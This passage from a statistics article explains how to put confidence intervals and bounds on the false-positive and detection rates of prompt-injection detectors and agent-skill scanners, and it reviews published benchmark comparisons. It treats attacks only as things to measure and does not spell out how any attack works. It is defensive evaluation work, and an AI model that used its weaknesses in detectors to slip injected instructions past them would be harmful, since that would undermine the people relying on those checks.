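In the basic experiment, they drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 datasets of each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They computed intervals for every dataset at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds, and the standard errors of the coverage were about 0.1 percentage points or less.

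At 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals had coverage close to their nominal levels even on small datasets, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian method and note that a single function in the Python library SciPy computes both Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

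The simulated coverage of 92.5% is only 2.5 points short of the nominal level, compared with the 63% calculated above for the same sample size, because the simulation drew true accuracies uniformly. Only about one in twenty of the simulated rates was below 5%, where the FPR of a usable detector should be. The 92.5% is an average over mostly mid-range rates, so it greatly overstates the coverage of Wald intervals for a low FPR.

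The bootstrap also performed poorly. This method draws many new datasets from the observed one, with replacement, and takes the interval from the spread of their rates. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per dataset, so the failure was not due to too few draws. Resampling can't create outcomes that the data lack, so if a test produced no flags, every resample has none and the interval shrinks to a point. Similarly, Mohl and colleagues had no bootstrap interval to plot for groups in which a scanner and the human reviewers agreed on every transcript. For 2 of 50, the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 10%, close to the Wald interval cut off at zero.

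*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, computes bootstrap intervals for the false-negative rate from 1,000 resamples of the attacks. It doesn't report its separate measure of the misses' severity when there are fewer than ten misses. It would make sense to be similarly cautious about the false-negative rate when misses are few, or to use a Wilson interval, which works with any number of misses.

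Three further experiments covered situations in which the simple binomial model is not enough.

In the first case, questions came in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text, and the model's accuracy varied between clusters. The usual correction increases the Wald standard error to account for correlated answers within a cluster. On small datasets, neither the plain nor the corrected Wald interval reached its nominal coverage, and Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals did not help because they also assume independent questions. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. A benign set with several variants of each prompt has the same structure, so switching from Wald to Wilson does not make its interval reliable.

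The second experiment compared two models. When the models answered separate sets of questions, the Wald interval for the difference in accuracy had far too little coverage on small samples, while Bayesian intervals performed very well. When both models answered the same questions, as two versions of a filter might run on the same benign set, the results were paired, and a question that was hard for one model tended to be hard for the other. On small paired datasets, all the non-Bayesian methods had coverage well below the intended level. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of the pairing, which can give narrower intervals because it uses the correlation. To fit it, they drew 10,000 sets of parameters from the prior, weighted each by how well it predicted the data, and resampled according to the weights. A simpler and still reasonable option was to ignore the pairing and use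 two separate Bayesian models.

The third experiment concerned the F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct. The Wald formula doesn't apply directly because F1 is not an average over items. Bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value less often than their nominal coverage, while Bayesian intervals built from the four outcome counts had close to nominal coverage.

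The main experiments may favour the Bayesian methods, because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that those methods used as their prior. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing accuracies from other distributions, including one centred near 17%, and by fixing them at 50%, 80% and 95%. With a mismatched prior, the Bayesian intervals for a single model were too wide on small datasets, but this problem faded fairly quickly as the datasets grew. The fixed accuracy of 95% is the case closest to a detector, since it corresponds to an FPR of 5%. None of the checks went as low as an FPR of 1%.

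They also accept that normal approximations are good enough when their assumptions hold, but still recommend the alternatives, which are just as easy to apply, do no worse on large samples and do much better on small ones. The alternatives are also fast enough, since their slowest Bayesian calculation took about 200 milliseconds. They add that nobody can say in advance how large a sample is large enough, because this depends on the context. Their full title refers to "fewer than a few hundred datapoints" to avoid suggesting a fixed cut-off. This last argument is especially strong for false-positive rates, because in the example from Brown and colleagues, with a true rate of 0.5%, even 954 items were not reliably enough.

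### Average accuracy or a guarantee

With Wald and the bootstrap ruled out, the main choice is between a method like Wilson, which has roughly 95% coverage on average, and one like Clopper–Pearson, which has at least 95% coverage in every case if the binomial model holds. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that Wilson's average coverage is 95.3% for samples of 20. Clopper–Pearson's coverage is often 98% or 99% at low rates.

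Statisticians disagree about whether a confidence interval should guarantee its stated coverage. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". In the published discussion, George Casella objected that a 95% interval should really have 95% coverage. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little, but favoured other methods that guarantee coverage with shorter intervals than Clopper–Pearson. Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so "95%" normally means about 95% in modern practice, and that guaranteeing coverage makes intervals wider.

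Thulin calculated that, for large n, a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is on average about 1/n longer than a Wilson or Jeffreys interval, whatever the true rate and confidence level. On 1,000 items the difference is about 0.1 percentage points, which hardly matters. On 50 items the approximation gives about 2 points, but if 2 items are flagged, the actual difference from Wilson is only 0.9 points, most of it at the lower end. Thulin also defends exact methods, arguing that the binomial model, unlike most models, can describe the data accurately, and notes that some regulators require them.

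The reply from Brown and colleagues carries some weight for benign sets. A benign set is seldom a random sample of independent prompts, and Clopper–Pearson's coverage guarantee depends on that assumption. Related prompts can easily cause a larger error than the difference between the two methods' upper limits, 13.5% and 13.7%. However, Wilson's good average coverage is taken over all true rates from 0% to 100%, and its coverage is weaker at the low rates where detectors operate. On 50 items, it is 91% at a true rate of 1% and 92% at 2%. This is tolerable because the intervals that miss the true FPR overstate it.

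The mid-P version of Clopper–Pearson is a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed count when solving the two equations. For 2 of 50, it gives an interval of 0.7% to 12.6%. Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion*, analysed 55 methods and looked separately at how often each one overestimates and underestimates the true rate. They recommend mid-P for general estimation, but say ordinary Clopper–Pearson may be better for comparing an observed rate with a theoretical one under controlled conditions. The Wald interval failed their tests even with 32 expected events.

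Recent AI papers differ in which interval they use, usually for a stated reason. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson because its groups of tasks are small and many of its rates are close to zero. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) also uses Wilson, because many of its tests produced no false positives and a normal interval would have zero width in those cases. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) prefers Clopper–Pearson for its coverage guarantee at counts near zero or the maximum. Particle physicists face the same choice when they measure how often a detector registers a particle. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) advises Clopper–Pearson when being conservative is essential and Wilson otherwise.

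For detectors, the Wilson interval is a good default for describing a result or plotting many rates side by side. Clopper–Pearson is better when somebody will rely on the interval as a safety margin, for example when a contract or a release decision depends on it. Teams should name the method they use and give the counts, so that readers can compute the other interval.

### When an upper bound is enough

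Often the only question is whether the FPR is low enough. A product team that can tolerate at most 5% doesn't mind if the true rate is 0.5% or 1%, so the lower end of the interval has no bearing on its decision. A one-sided upper bound answers the question directly. The 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one has a probability of 5%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

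For 2 of 50, this bound is 12.1%. It is lower than the two-sided interval's upper end of 13.7% because the whole 5% risk of error is on one side. The team should choose between the two forms before it sees the result, or it may pick whichever number looks better. For the TPR, the team needs to know whether the filter catches enough attacks, so the useful figure is a lower bound, which is about 64% for 45 of 60.

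One-sided claims need more care in the choice of method. Gillibert and colleagues give the example of a drug trial that claims the rate of adverse events is below the upper end of a 95% interval. The risk that this claim is false is about 2.5% if the method misses equally often on each side, but otherwise it could be anywhere between 0% and 5%, and the reader can't tell where. A two-sided interval can have good total coverage even when it misses too often on one side, because it misses less often on the other. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that Wilson's method relies on this compensation, while the Jeffreys interval is more accurate on each side separately.

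*Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) attributes the extra difficulty to skewness. When the true rate is low, the possible counts cluster near zero with a long tail above, so a symmetric normal curve fits neither side well. In the running example, a one-sided Wilson bound with z = 1.645 is 11.4%, compared with 12.1% for Clopper–Pearson. But if the true FPR were just above 11.4%, a test on 50 prompts would produce two or fewer flags 6.5% of the time, so the Wilson bound would fall below the true rate more often than the stated 5%. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) describes Clopper–Pearson as the gold standard for such intervals because it guarantees the coverage of each one-sided limit at every true rate. For a claim that the FPR is below some value, that guarantee is worth the slightly higher bound.

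A two-sided interval is still the right choice when the result could matter in either direction. A developer who wants to know whether a new version of the filter has changed, or a researcher who disputes another team's high FPR, needs the lower limit as well. A paper should also give both limits when it is unclear how readers will use its figures. For the running example, the full statement is "2 of 50 benign prompts (4%; 95% Clopper–Pearson interval 0.5% to 13.7%)". A team that only needs to show that its rate is acceptably low could write "2 of 50 benign prompts (4%; one-sided 95% upper bound 12.1%)", though this bound is too high to support a claim that the rate is below 5%, or even 10%.

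## No false positives observed, and how many items a claim needs

Suppose the team improves its filter, and the new version flags none of 50 new benign prompts. The observed FPR is 0%, but the true rate may well be higher, so the team needs to know how high it could be.

### The rule of three

The 95% upper bound is the true rate p at which the chance of no flags, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

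For 50 prompts the bound is 5.8%. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for a count of zero. Taking logarithms gives a version that needs no calculator:

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00, \qquad \ln(1-p)\approx -p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_U \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test flags none of n benign items, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is 6% for 50 prompts, 3% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. The approximation is always too high, by about four percentage points at 10 items (30% instead of 25.9%) but only half a point at 30. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

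The rule is well known in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples above 30, as a reminder to surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths or complications.

Other methods give different limits for the same 0 of 50:

| Method | Upper limit | On large sets, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, one-sided 95% | 5.8% | 3.00/n |
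| Rule of three | 6.0% | 3/n |
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided 95% | 7.1% | 3.69/n |
| Wilson, two-sided 95% | 7.1% | 3.84/n |

A two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval has a 2.5% risk of error at each end. With zero flags, the lower limit is 0% and the true rate cannot be below it, so only the risk at the upper end remains. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out that such an interval gives 97.5% confidence.

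Wilson's upper limit reduces to z²/(n + z²) when the count is zero. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson use different criteria, and their two-sided 95% limits are close only because z² (3.84) happens to be close to −ln 0.025 (3.69). The one-sided Wilson bound, 5.1% here, is again too low, so the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound or the rule of three is the better choice for an upper bound.

The 3 in the rule limits the expected number of flags in another test of the same size, not the actual number. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise people who confuse the two, and suggest a "Rule of Four" for future counts. Suppose the filter flags none of 50 prompts and then 4 of another 50. If nothing about the filter or the prompts has changed, four flags among the 100 prompts would all fall in the second set 5.9% of the time. Four flags are therefore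 not enough to show at the 5% level that the filter has got worse, but five would be, since all five would fall in the second set only 2.8% of the time.

### Best estimates and the choice of prior

An upper bound is a poor estimate of the true rate because it is set high on purpose. For zero counts, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose the estimate 2/(5n) in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, which gives 0.8% for 50 items. In their example, a hospital changes its treatment of sepsis and then sees no preventable deaths in 50 patients, compared with a national rate of 1%. They conclude that the 0.8% suggests an improvement. That conclusion is too strong, because a hospital whose rate was still 1% would have had a 61% chance of seeing none.

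A Bayesian analysis can give both an estimate and a bound, but with zero flags the result depends heavily on the prior. For 0 of 50, the 95% upper bound is 5.7% with the uniform prior and 3.8% with the Jeffreys prior, although both are supposed to add little information. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that symmetric priors like these can push the bound arbitrarily close to zero. If a symmetric prior puts most of its weight near 0% and 100%, observing no flags removes the weight near 100% and leaves the rest concentrated near zero.

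Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use a prior based on what they already know. Their example is a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is twelve times the known rate of 0.15% for the old agent. If the analyst expected a rate of about 0.15% before the test and was 95% sure that it was below 0.75%, the bound after the test is 0.11%. They also object that a uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the rate is above 50%, which nobody would believe about such a drug or about a filter on harmless text.

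Of the "non-informative" priors, Tuyl and colleagues defend the uniform one. It has the practical advantage of agreeing with the rule of three, since its bound for n items equals the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for n + 1.

An informative prior is harder to justify for a published false-positive rate than for a private decision. Readers will find the 0.11% persuasive only if they accept the analyst's expectations, and a filter's developer has an interest in expecting a low rate. A developer who uses such a prior should publish it, along with the count and the ordinary bound.

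Winkler and colleagues are more convincing when they warn against using an upper bound in further calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave an upper bound of 0.023% on the test's FPR. The probability that she was ill was just under 2%, given that bound, a TPR of 99.9% and a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000. It was 5.3% with their best estimate of the FPR, 1 in 14,000. The supposedly conservative bound understated the danger to the child by making a false alarm seem more likely. Someone deciding whether to investigate a filter's alert could make the same mistake by using an upper bound on the filter's FPR.

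### Zero counts in practice and the right denominator

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an FPR of 0% for SkillFortify, a scanner that looks for malicious "skills", the third-party add-ons that extend AI agents. SkillFortify flagged none of 270 benign skills. The paper gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 1.4%, and the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is 1.1%. Both upper limits are well below Bhardwaj's target of 5%. Each of the three skill formats also meets the target on its own, because zero flags on 90 benign skills gives an upper bound of 3.3%.

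These bounds apply to skills like the ones tested, and they assume the skills are independent even though a program generated them. Bhardwaj generated them to contain no malicious behaviour, and acknowledges that real skills would be a harder test because many run interpreters or contact the network for legitimate reasons.

The bound also depends on n counting only the items that could have produced the error. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested "gates", programs that check an AI agent's work before the system counts a task as finished. They took correct pieces of work and produced 209 damaged versions and 62 harmlessly edited ones. The gates accepted none of the damaged versions and rejected none of the harmlessly edited ones. An earlier version of the paper used all 271 items to calculate the upper bound on the rate of wrongly accepting damaged work and obtained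 1.4%, a mistake that an outside review found. Only damaged work can be wrongly accepted, so the correct n is 209 and the bound is 1.8%.

The same mistake would have mattered more for the gates' false positives. With only 62 harmless items, the upper limit on the rate of wrongly rejecting good work is 5.8%. Dividing by 271 would have made that limit look four times lower.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran into two other problems with denominators. One group of 38 items contained no harmless edits, so they wrote "not measured" instead of "0 false rejections", which would have been true but uninformative. In an earlier run, the gates returned an error on 84 of 233 items. Those items dropped out of the calculation, and the rate for the rest looked perfect. For a filter, the equivalent would be benign inputs that are too long or time out. A report should state how many there were and what happened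 to them.

Their zero also came after they had used the same kinds of damage to find and repair 47 defects in the gates. They then left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind of damage, which kept a document's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such items, or 23%. The earlier limit of 1.8% did not apply to this kind of damage because the earlier test had not included it.

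*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* tries to lower the bound by adding items. It tested content checks on harmless messages built from templates, first with 100 messages in each test condition and then with 10,000, and found no false positives. The paper describes its upper bounds as Wilson's, but they don't all match Wilson's formula:

| Messages, none flagged | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | Bound in the paper |
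|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.70% | 3.62% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.0384% | 0.0369% | 0.0384% |
| 1,000,000 (projected) | 0.000384% | 0.000369% | 0.00037% |

The bounds for 100 and 1,000,000 messages use the Clopper–Pearson method, and the bound for 10,000 uses the Wilson method. The difference between the two methods' bounds is too small to affect any decision.

More importantly, the 0% applies only to the content checks, not to the whole product. With its monitor for unusual behaviour on, the most heavily protected version of the software flagged between 8,472 and all 10,000 of the harmless messages in each category. The test sent about 250 messages a second, and the monitor treats 60 a minute as suspicious. The paper calls the flagging correct behaviour under an unrealistic load, which is fair. The paper also doesn't claim that the result generalises beyond its templates, and generating more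 messages from them would not justify that claim.

### Items needed to show that a rate is low

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of items a team needs, with no flags, to claim with 95% confidence that the FPR is below p:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* works through the case of a 1% defect rate in manufacturing. The formula gives 298.07, which rounds up to 299. If the filter flags one or two items, the team needs more:

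| Flags | FPR below 5% | FPR below 1% | FPR below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

Compared with no flags, one flag raises the number of benign prompts needed by nearly 60%, and two flags roughly double it. The original filter flagged 2 of 50 prompts. To support a claim that its false-positive rate is below 5%, it would have had to flag only 2 of 124.

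The formula also gives the lowest upper bound that an existing benign set can support. With no flags, the bound would be 3.0% on the 100 benign requests in JailbreakBench, 1.2% on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest and 0.9% on the 339 prompts in NotInject. No result on XSTest could therefore support a claim that the rate is below 1%. The same limits apply to subgroups, so claiming a rate below 1% for each of eight categories requires at least 299 items per category, or 2,392 in total.

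These are minimum numbers for making the claim, and a good filter can still miss out on it by bad luck. The next table shows the chance of success for three ways of testing whether the FPR is below 1%:

| Test | True FPR 0.1% | True FPR 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 299 items, no flags allowed | 74% | 22% |
| 473 items, up to 1 flag | 92% | 32% |
| 628 items, up to 2 flags | 97% | 39% |

A filter with a true rate of 0.5% comfortably meets the requirement, yet it would fail each of the three tests more often than not. Teams that expect a rate close to the limit need far larger sets. When the true rate is 0.1%, moving from 299 to 473 items cuts the chance of failure from 26% to 8%, which may well be worth the extra prompts.

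The team has to choose one of these tests before it sees any results. Suppose it runs 299 items, gets one flag, and then adds 174 more items to try to pass the 473-item test. A filter with a true FPR of exactly 1% would pass at one stage or the other 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise the risk again. Some methods let a team check the results at any time, but they give wider intervals. In one analysis by Bhardwaj and colleagues, such a bound was 19%, compared with 7% for a related method with a fixed sample size.

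### Items needed to estimate a rate

Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% is much easier than measuring an FPR of about 0.1% accurately. For the second task, Berlin gives a planning rule based on the normal approximation. The 95% interval extends about 2√(p/n) on each side of the observed rate when p is small. If the team wants this half-width to be no more than a fraction r of the rate, then

$$2\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} = rp \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{4}{r^2p}$$

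| Expected FPR | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 640 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |
| 0.001% | 1.6 million | 6.4 million | 40 million |

To measure an FPR of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value (0.075% to 0.125%), a team needs about 64,000 benign items. To show that the FPR is below 0.1%, a team needs only 2,995 items if none are flagged, but a filter whose rate is close to 0.1% would rarely produce that result.

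The expected number of flags, np, is 4/r² in every row, so relative precision depends on the number of false positives the test produces. A range of 50% either way requires about 16 false positives, a range of 25% about 64, and a range of 10% about 400. For example, in Berlin's test on card payments, the detector flagged 13 of 139,315 honest transactions, and the exact interval for the FPR ran from 0.0050% to 0.0160%, so the upper end was more than three times the lower.

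The rule is only for planning, because the team has to guess p in advance and the normal approximation is rough at low counts. With 16 flags, the exact interval runs from about 43% below the observed rate to 62% above it. Berlin recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval for the final result.

For the TPR, which is usually not close to zero, the half-width h in absolute terms is more useful:

$$n \approx \frac{4p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

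Measuring a TPR of about 75% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 300 attacks. The 60 attacks in the running example measure it to within about 11 points.

Berlin had studied the same problem for antivirus software ten years earlier. In *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, Berlin and Saxe (2016) used the exact binomial distribution to find the sample size at which the observed rate would be close enough to the true one in 95% of tests. They concluded that testers needed about a million benign files to measure an FPR to within half its value, and about 10,000 malware samples to measure a TPR to within 1%. The million applies to the lowest FPRs they considered, around 0.001%. The planning rule gives 16,000 benign files for an FPR of 0.1%, the top of their range, and only 1,600 benign prompts for a prompt filter with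 an FPR of about 1%.

Berlin and Saxe also found that small tests tend to underestimate low FPRs. The observed FPR is correct on average because a few results that are much too high offset the many that are too low.

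## Thresholds chosen on the benign items themselves

The intervals and bounds so far assume that the team fixed the threshold before looking at any scores. Researchers who compare detectors often fix the FPR instead, usually at 1%, and set the threshold from the benign scores. They then report the share of attacks whose scores reach that threshold, which they call the TPR at 1% FPR.

### Calculating the TPR at a fixed FPR

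With 100 benign prompts, the tester sets the threshold at the highest benign score, so the detector flags one of the 100. The tester then counts the attacks that score at least as high. If 45 of 60 attacks do, the TPR at 1% FPR is 75%. In general, a threshold at the k-th highest of n benign scores flags k of them.

Jacob and colleagues make a good case for this metric. Benign inputs usually far outnumber attacks, so a default threshold that treats both kinds of error as equally bad produces too many false alarms. They therefore compare detectors at false-positive rates of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%. Earlier work mostly reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input. The AUC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use.

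| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptShield, largest version | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

PromptGuard has a much higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at an FPR of 1%. It catches more at 0.1% and fewer at 0.05%.

The tester chooses the FPR in this metric instead of measuring it. If the threshold is the top score among 100 benign prompts, every detector gets an FPR of 1% on those prompts, even one that assigns scores at random. The true FPR may be well above or below 1%.

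### The true FPR behind a chosen threshold

If scores are continuous, so that there are no ties, the share of all benign prompts of a given kind that score at least as high as a randomly drawn one is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This is because one prompt in ten belongs to the top tenth, one in a hundred to the top hundredth, and so on. When the threshold is the k-th highest of n benign scores, its true FPR, q, is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers.

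For q to exceed some value p, fewer than k of the n prompts must belong to the top share p. The binomial model gives the probability of that:

$$P(q > p) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$$

This is the upper tail of a beta distribution, so

$$q \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{k}{n+1}$$

The mean is k/(n + 1) because n random points divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and k of those gaps lie below the k-th point.

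For k = 1 and n = 100, the formula reduces to (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The mean true FPR is 0.99%, but the central 95% range runs from about 0.03% to 3.6%, and the true FPR has a 13% chance of exceeding 2%. These figures don't depend on the detector, so the team could have calculated the range before writing any prompts.

| Benign items | Rank of the threshold | Central 95% range of the true FPR | Chance that it exceeds 1% |
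|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1st | 0.03% to 3.6% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10th | 0.48% to 1.7% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 100th | 0.81% to 1.2% | 49% |

As the number of benign items grows, the true FPR gets closer to 1%, but the chance that it exceeds 1% rises towards one half. A larger set therefore makes the true FPR exceed the limit by less, but not less often.

The exact position of the threshold between two benign scores also matters. In the running example, every threshold from 0.88 down to just above 0.71 flags 2 of the 50 benign prompts, an observed FPR of 4%. A team that always set the threshold at the second-highest benign score, here 0.88, would have an average true FPR of 3.9% (2/51). Always setting it just above the third-highest, here 0.71, catches seven more attacks in this example but raises the average true FPR to 5.9% (3/51). A tester who looks for the best TPR with an observed FPR of no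 more than 1% also chooses the lowest threshold that meets the limit. With 100 benign prompts, the true FPR then averages 2.0% and exceeds 1% in 74% of tests.

Even in a large test, a very low FPR target depends on very few benign items. Jacob and colleagues used about 24,000 inputs, including the attacks, so fewer than 12 benign inputs determine the threshold for an FPR of 0.05%. Even if all 24,000 had been benign, a threshold set at the twelfth-highest score could have a true FPR anywhere from 0.026% to 0.082%. When they increased the training data from 5,000 to 20,000 examples, the TPR at 0.05% FPR fell from 50.7% to 47.5%, while the TPR at 1% FPR rose from 89.6% to 94.8%. The fall may be real, but a handful of benign scores could also have caused it.

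### How the uncertainty affects the TPR

The number of attacks caught depends on the threshold, so it also varies with the benign sample used to set that threshold. Suppose that a detector's benign scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that its attack scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 3. At a true FPR of 1%, the detector catches 75% of attacks. If the threshold is set at the top score of 100 benign prompts, the 95% range for the true FPR is 0.03% to 3.6%. The true TPR over that range runs from 32% to 89%. The Wilson interval for 45 of 60 attacks is only 63% to 84%, because it is calculated for a fixed threshold and reflects only the variation from the choice of attacks.

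For a target FPR of α, n benign items and m attacks, the standard error of the TPR is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m} + s^2\,\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

where s is the slope of the ROC curve at that point, the gain in TPR for each point of FPR. At low false-positive rates the curve is usually steep, and in this example s is about 12. With 60 attacks and 100 benign prompts, the first term alone gives a margin of 11 points either way, and both terms together give 26. Collecting 6,000 attacks would reduce the margin only to 23 points, whereas 10,000 benign prompts with the original 60 attacks would bring it back to 11. (With k = 1 the formula is only a rough guide.)

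The slope depends on how densely benign and attack scores lie around the threshold, which is hard to estimate from a few items. *Interval estimation for operating characteristic of continuous biomarkers* describes the same difficulty in medical tests. Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. According to RDocumentation, one function in the statistics language R rebuilds the ROC curve from each resample and reads off the TPR at the required FPR. Platt, Hanley and Yang (2000), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity of a Quantitative Diagnostic Test*, adopted the bootstrap because formulas that assume normally distributed scores can fail on other data, and existing methods without that assumption had low power. But no resample can contain a benign score above the highest one observed, so the bootstrap is least reliable when only one or two scores determine the threshold.

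*pROC*, an article on software for ROC curves, gives a medical example of the difference between fixing the threshold and fixing the FPR. The interval for a clinical score's TPR was 26% to 54% at a fixed threshold, and 33% to 69% at a fixed FPR of 10%. The first interval applies to a test used with that particular threshold. The second is suited to comparing tests, and it is wider partly because the threshold is uncertain.

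### Fifteen detectors at an FPR of 1%

Liu used the TPR at 1% FPR to compare fifteen prompt-injection detectors and two general-purpose language models that acted as judges. The tests covered AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers with planted attacks. These are the results for five of the detectors:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
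| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A detector's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. False-positive rates at the default threshold were much more consistent between the agent benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.67.

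Liu traces the pattern to the form of the training data. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, but it contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the τ-bench test only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the nine it had not seen, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on attacks planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched Horizon-Labs' five most relevant training sources and found no attack text from any of the benchmarks.

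A default threshold would have hidden much of this. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of injections on AgentDojo but also flags 20% of benign outputs.

Liu set each 1% threshold on the same benign outputs used for the evaluation and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because anyone deploying a detector has to choose its threshold in advance. Much of the advantage probably comes from giving each detector a separate threshold for each benchmark, whereas a product would normally have only one.

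The benign sets contained 1,533 outputs for τ-bench, 1,200 for BIPIA, and 585 and 975 for two groups of AgentDojo attacks. If the items are independent, the true FPR is 0.55% to 1.5% for a threshold at the 15th-highest τ-bench score and 0.52% to 1.6% for one at the 12th-highest BIPIA score. This uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between PIGuard's 2.1% and 95.1%.

Comparisons between detectors with closer TPRs are less certain. The two judges had almost the same TPR on AgentDojo, 57.4% for Qwen and 55.3% for Llama. Liu's bootstrap intervals, which resample both the benign outputs and the attacks, are 52.5% to 62.7% for Qwen but 26.6% to 75.2% for Llama. A Wilson interval for Llama, based only on the 432 injected outputs, would be 51% to 60%. Liu attributes the width of Llama's bootstrap interval to a few high-scoring benign outputs, which make its threshold unstable. We can't tell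 from these data whether Llama is better or worse than Qwen, or than Prismor at 72.2%.

The AgentDojo sets also contain repeated outputs, so they have fewer distinct items than their totals. Liu replayed the same 339 tool calls with each type of attack and counted an output as benign if the attack had not changed it. The totals fit 195 unchanged outputs per replay, since 585 is 3 × 195 and 975 is 5 × 195. On the smaller set, flagging one distinct output counts as 3 flags in 585, and flagging two counts as 6, which is already over 1%. The threshold therefore depends on the one or two highest-scoring outputs, and a threshold set at the highest of 195 scores has a true FPR between 0.01% and 1.9%. If the bootstrap treated the copies as separate items, even Llama's wide interval is probably too narrow.

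### Measuring on separate benign items

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one benign set and measure the FPR on another. With the threshold fixed, the number of false positives in the second set is binomial, so the usual confidence intervals apply. Berlin did this with the card payments. The threshold was chosen to flag 1% of one set of transactions and flagged 0.9999% of them, so only the 1.023% it flagged among 139,315 others is a measurement of the FPR.

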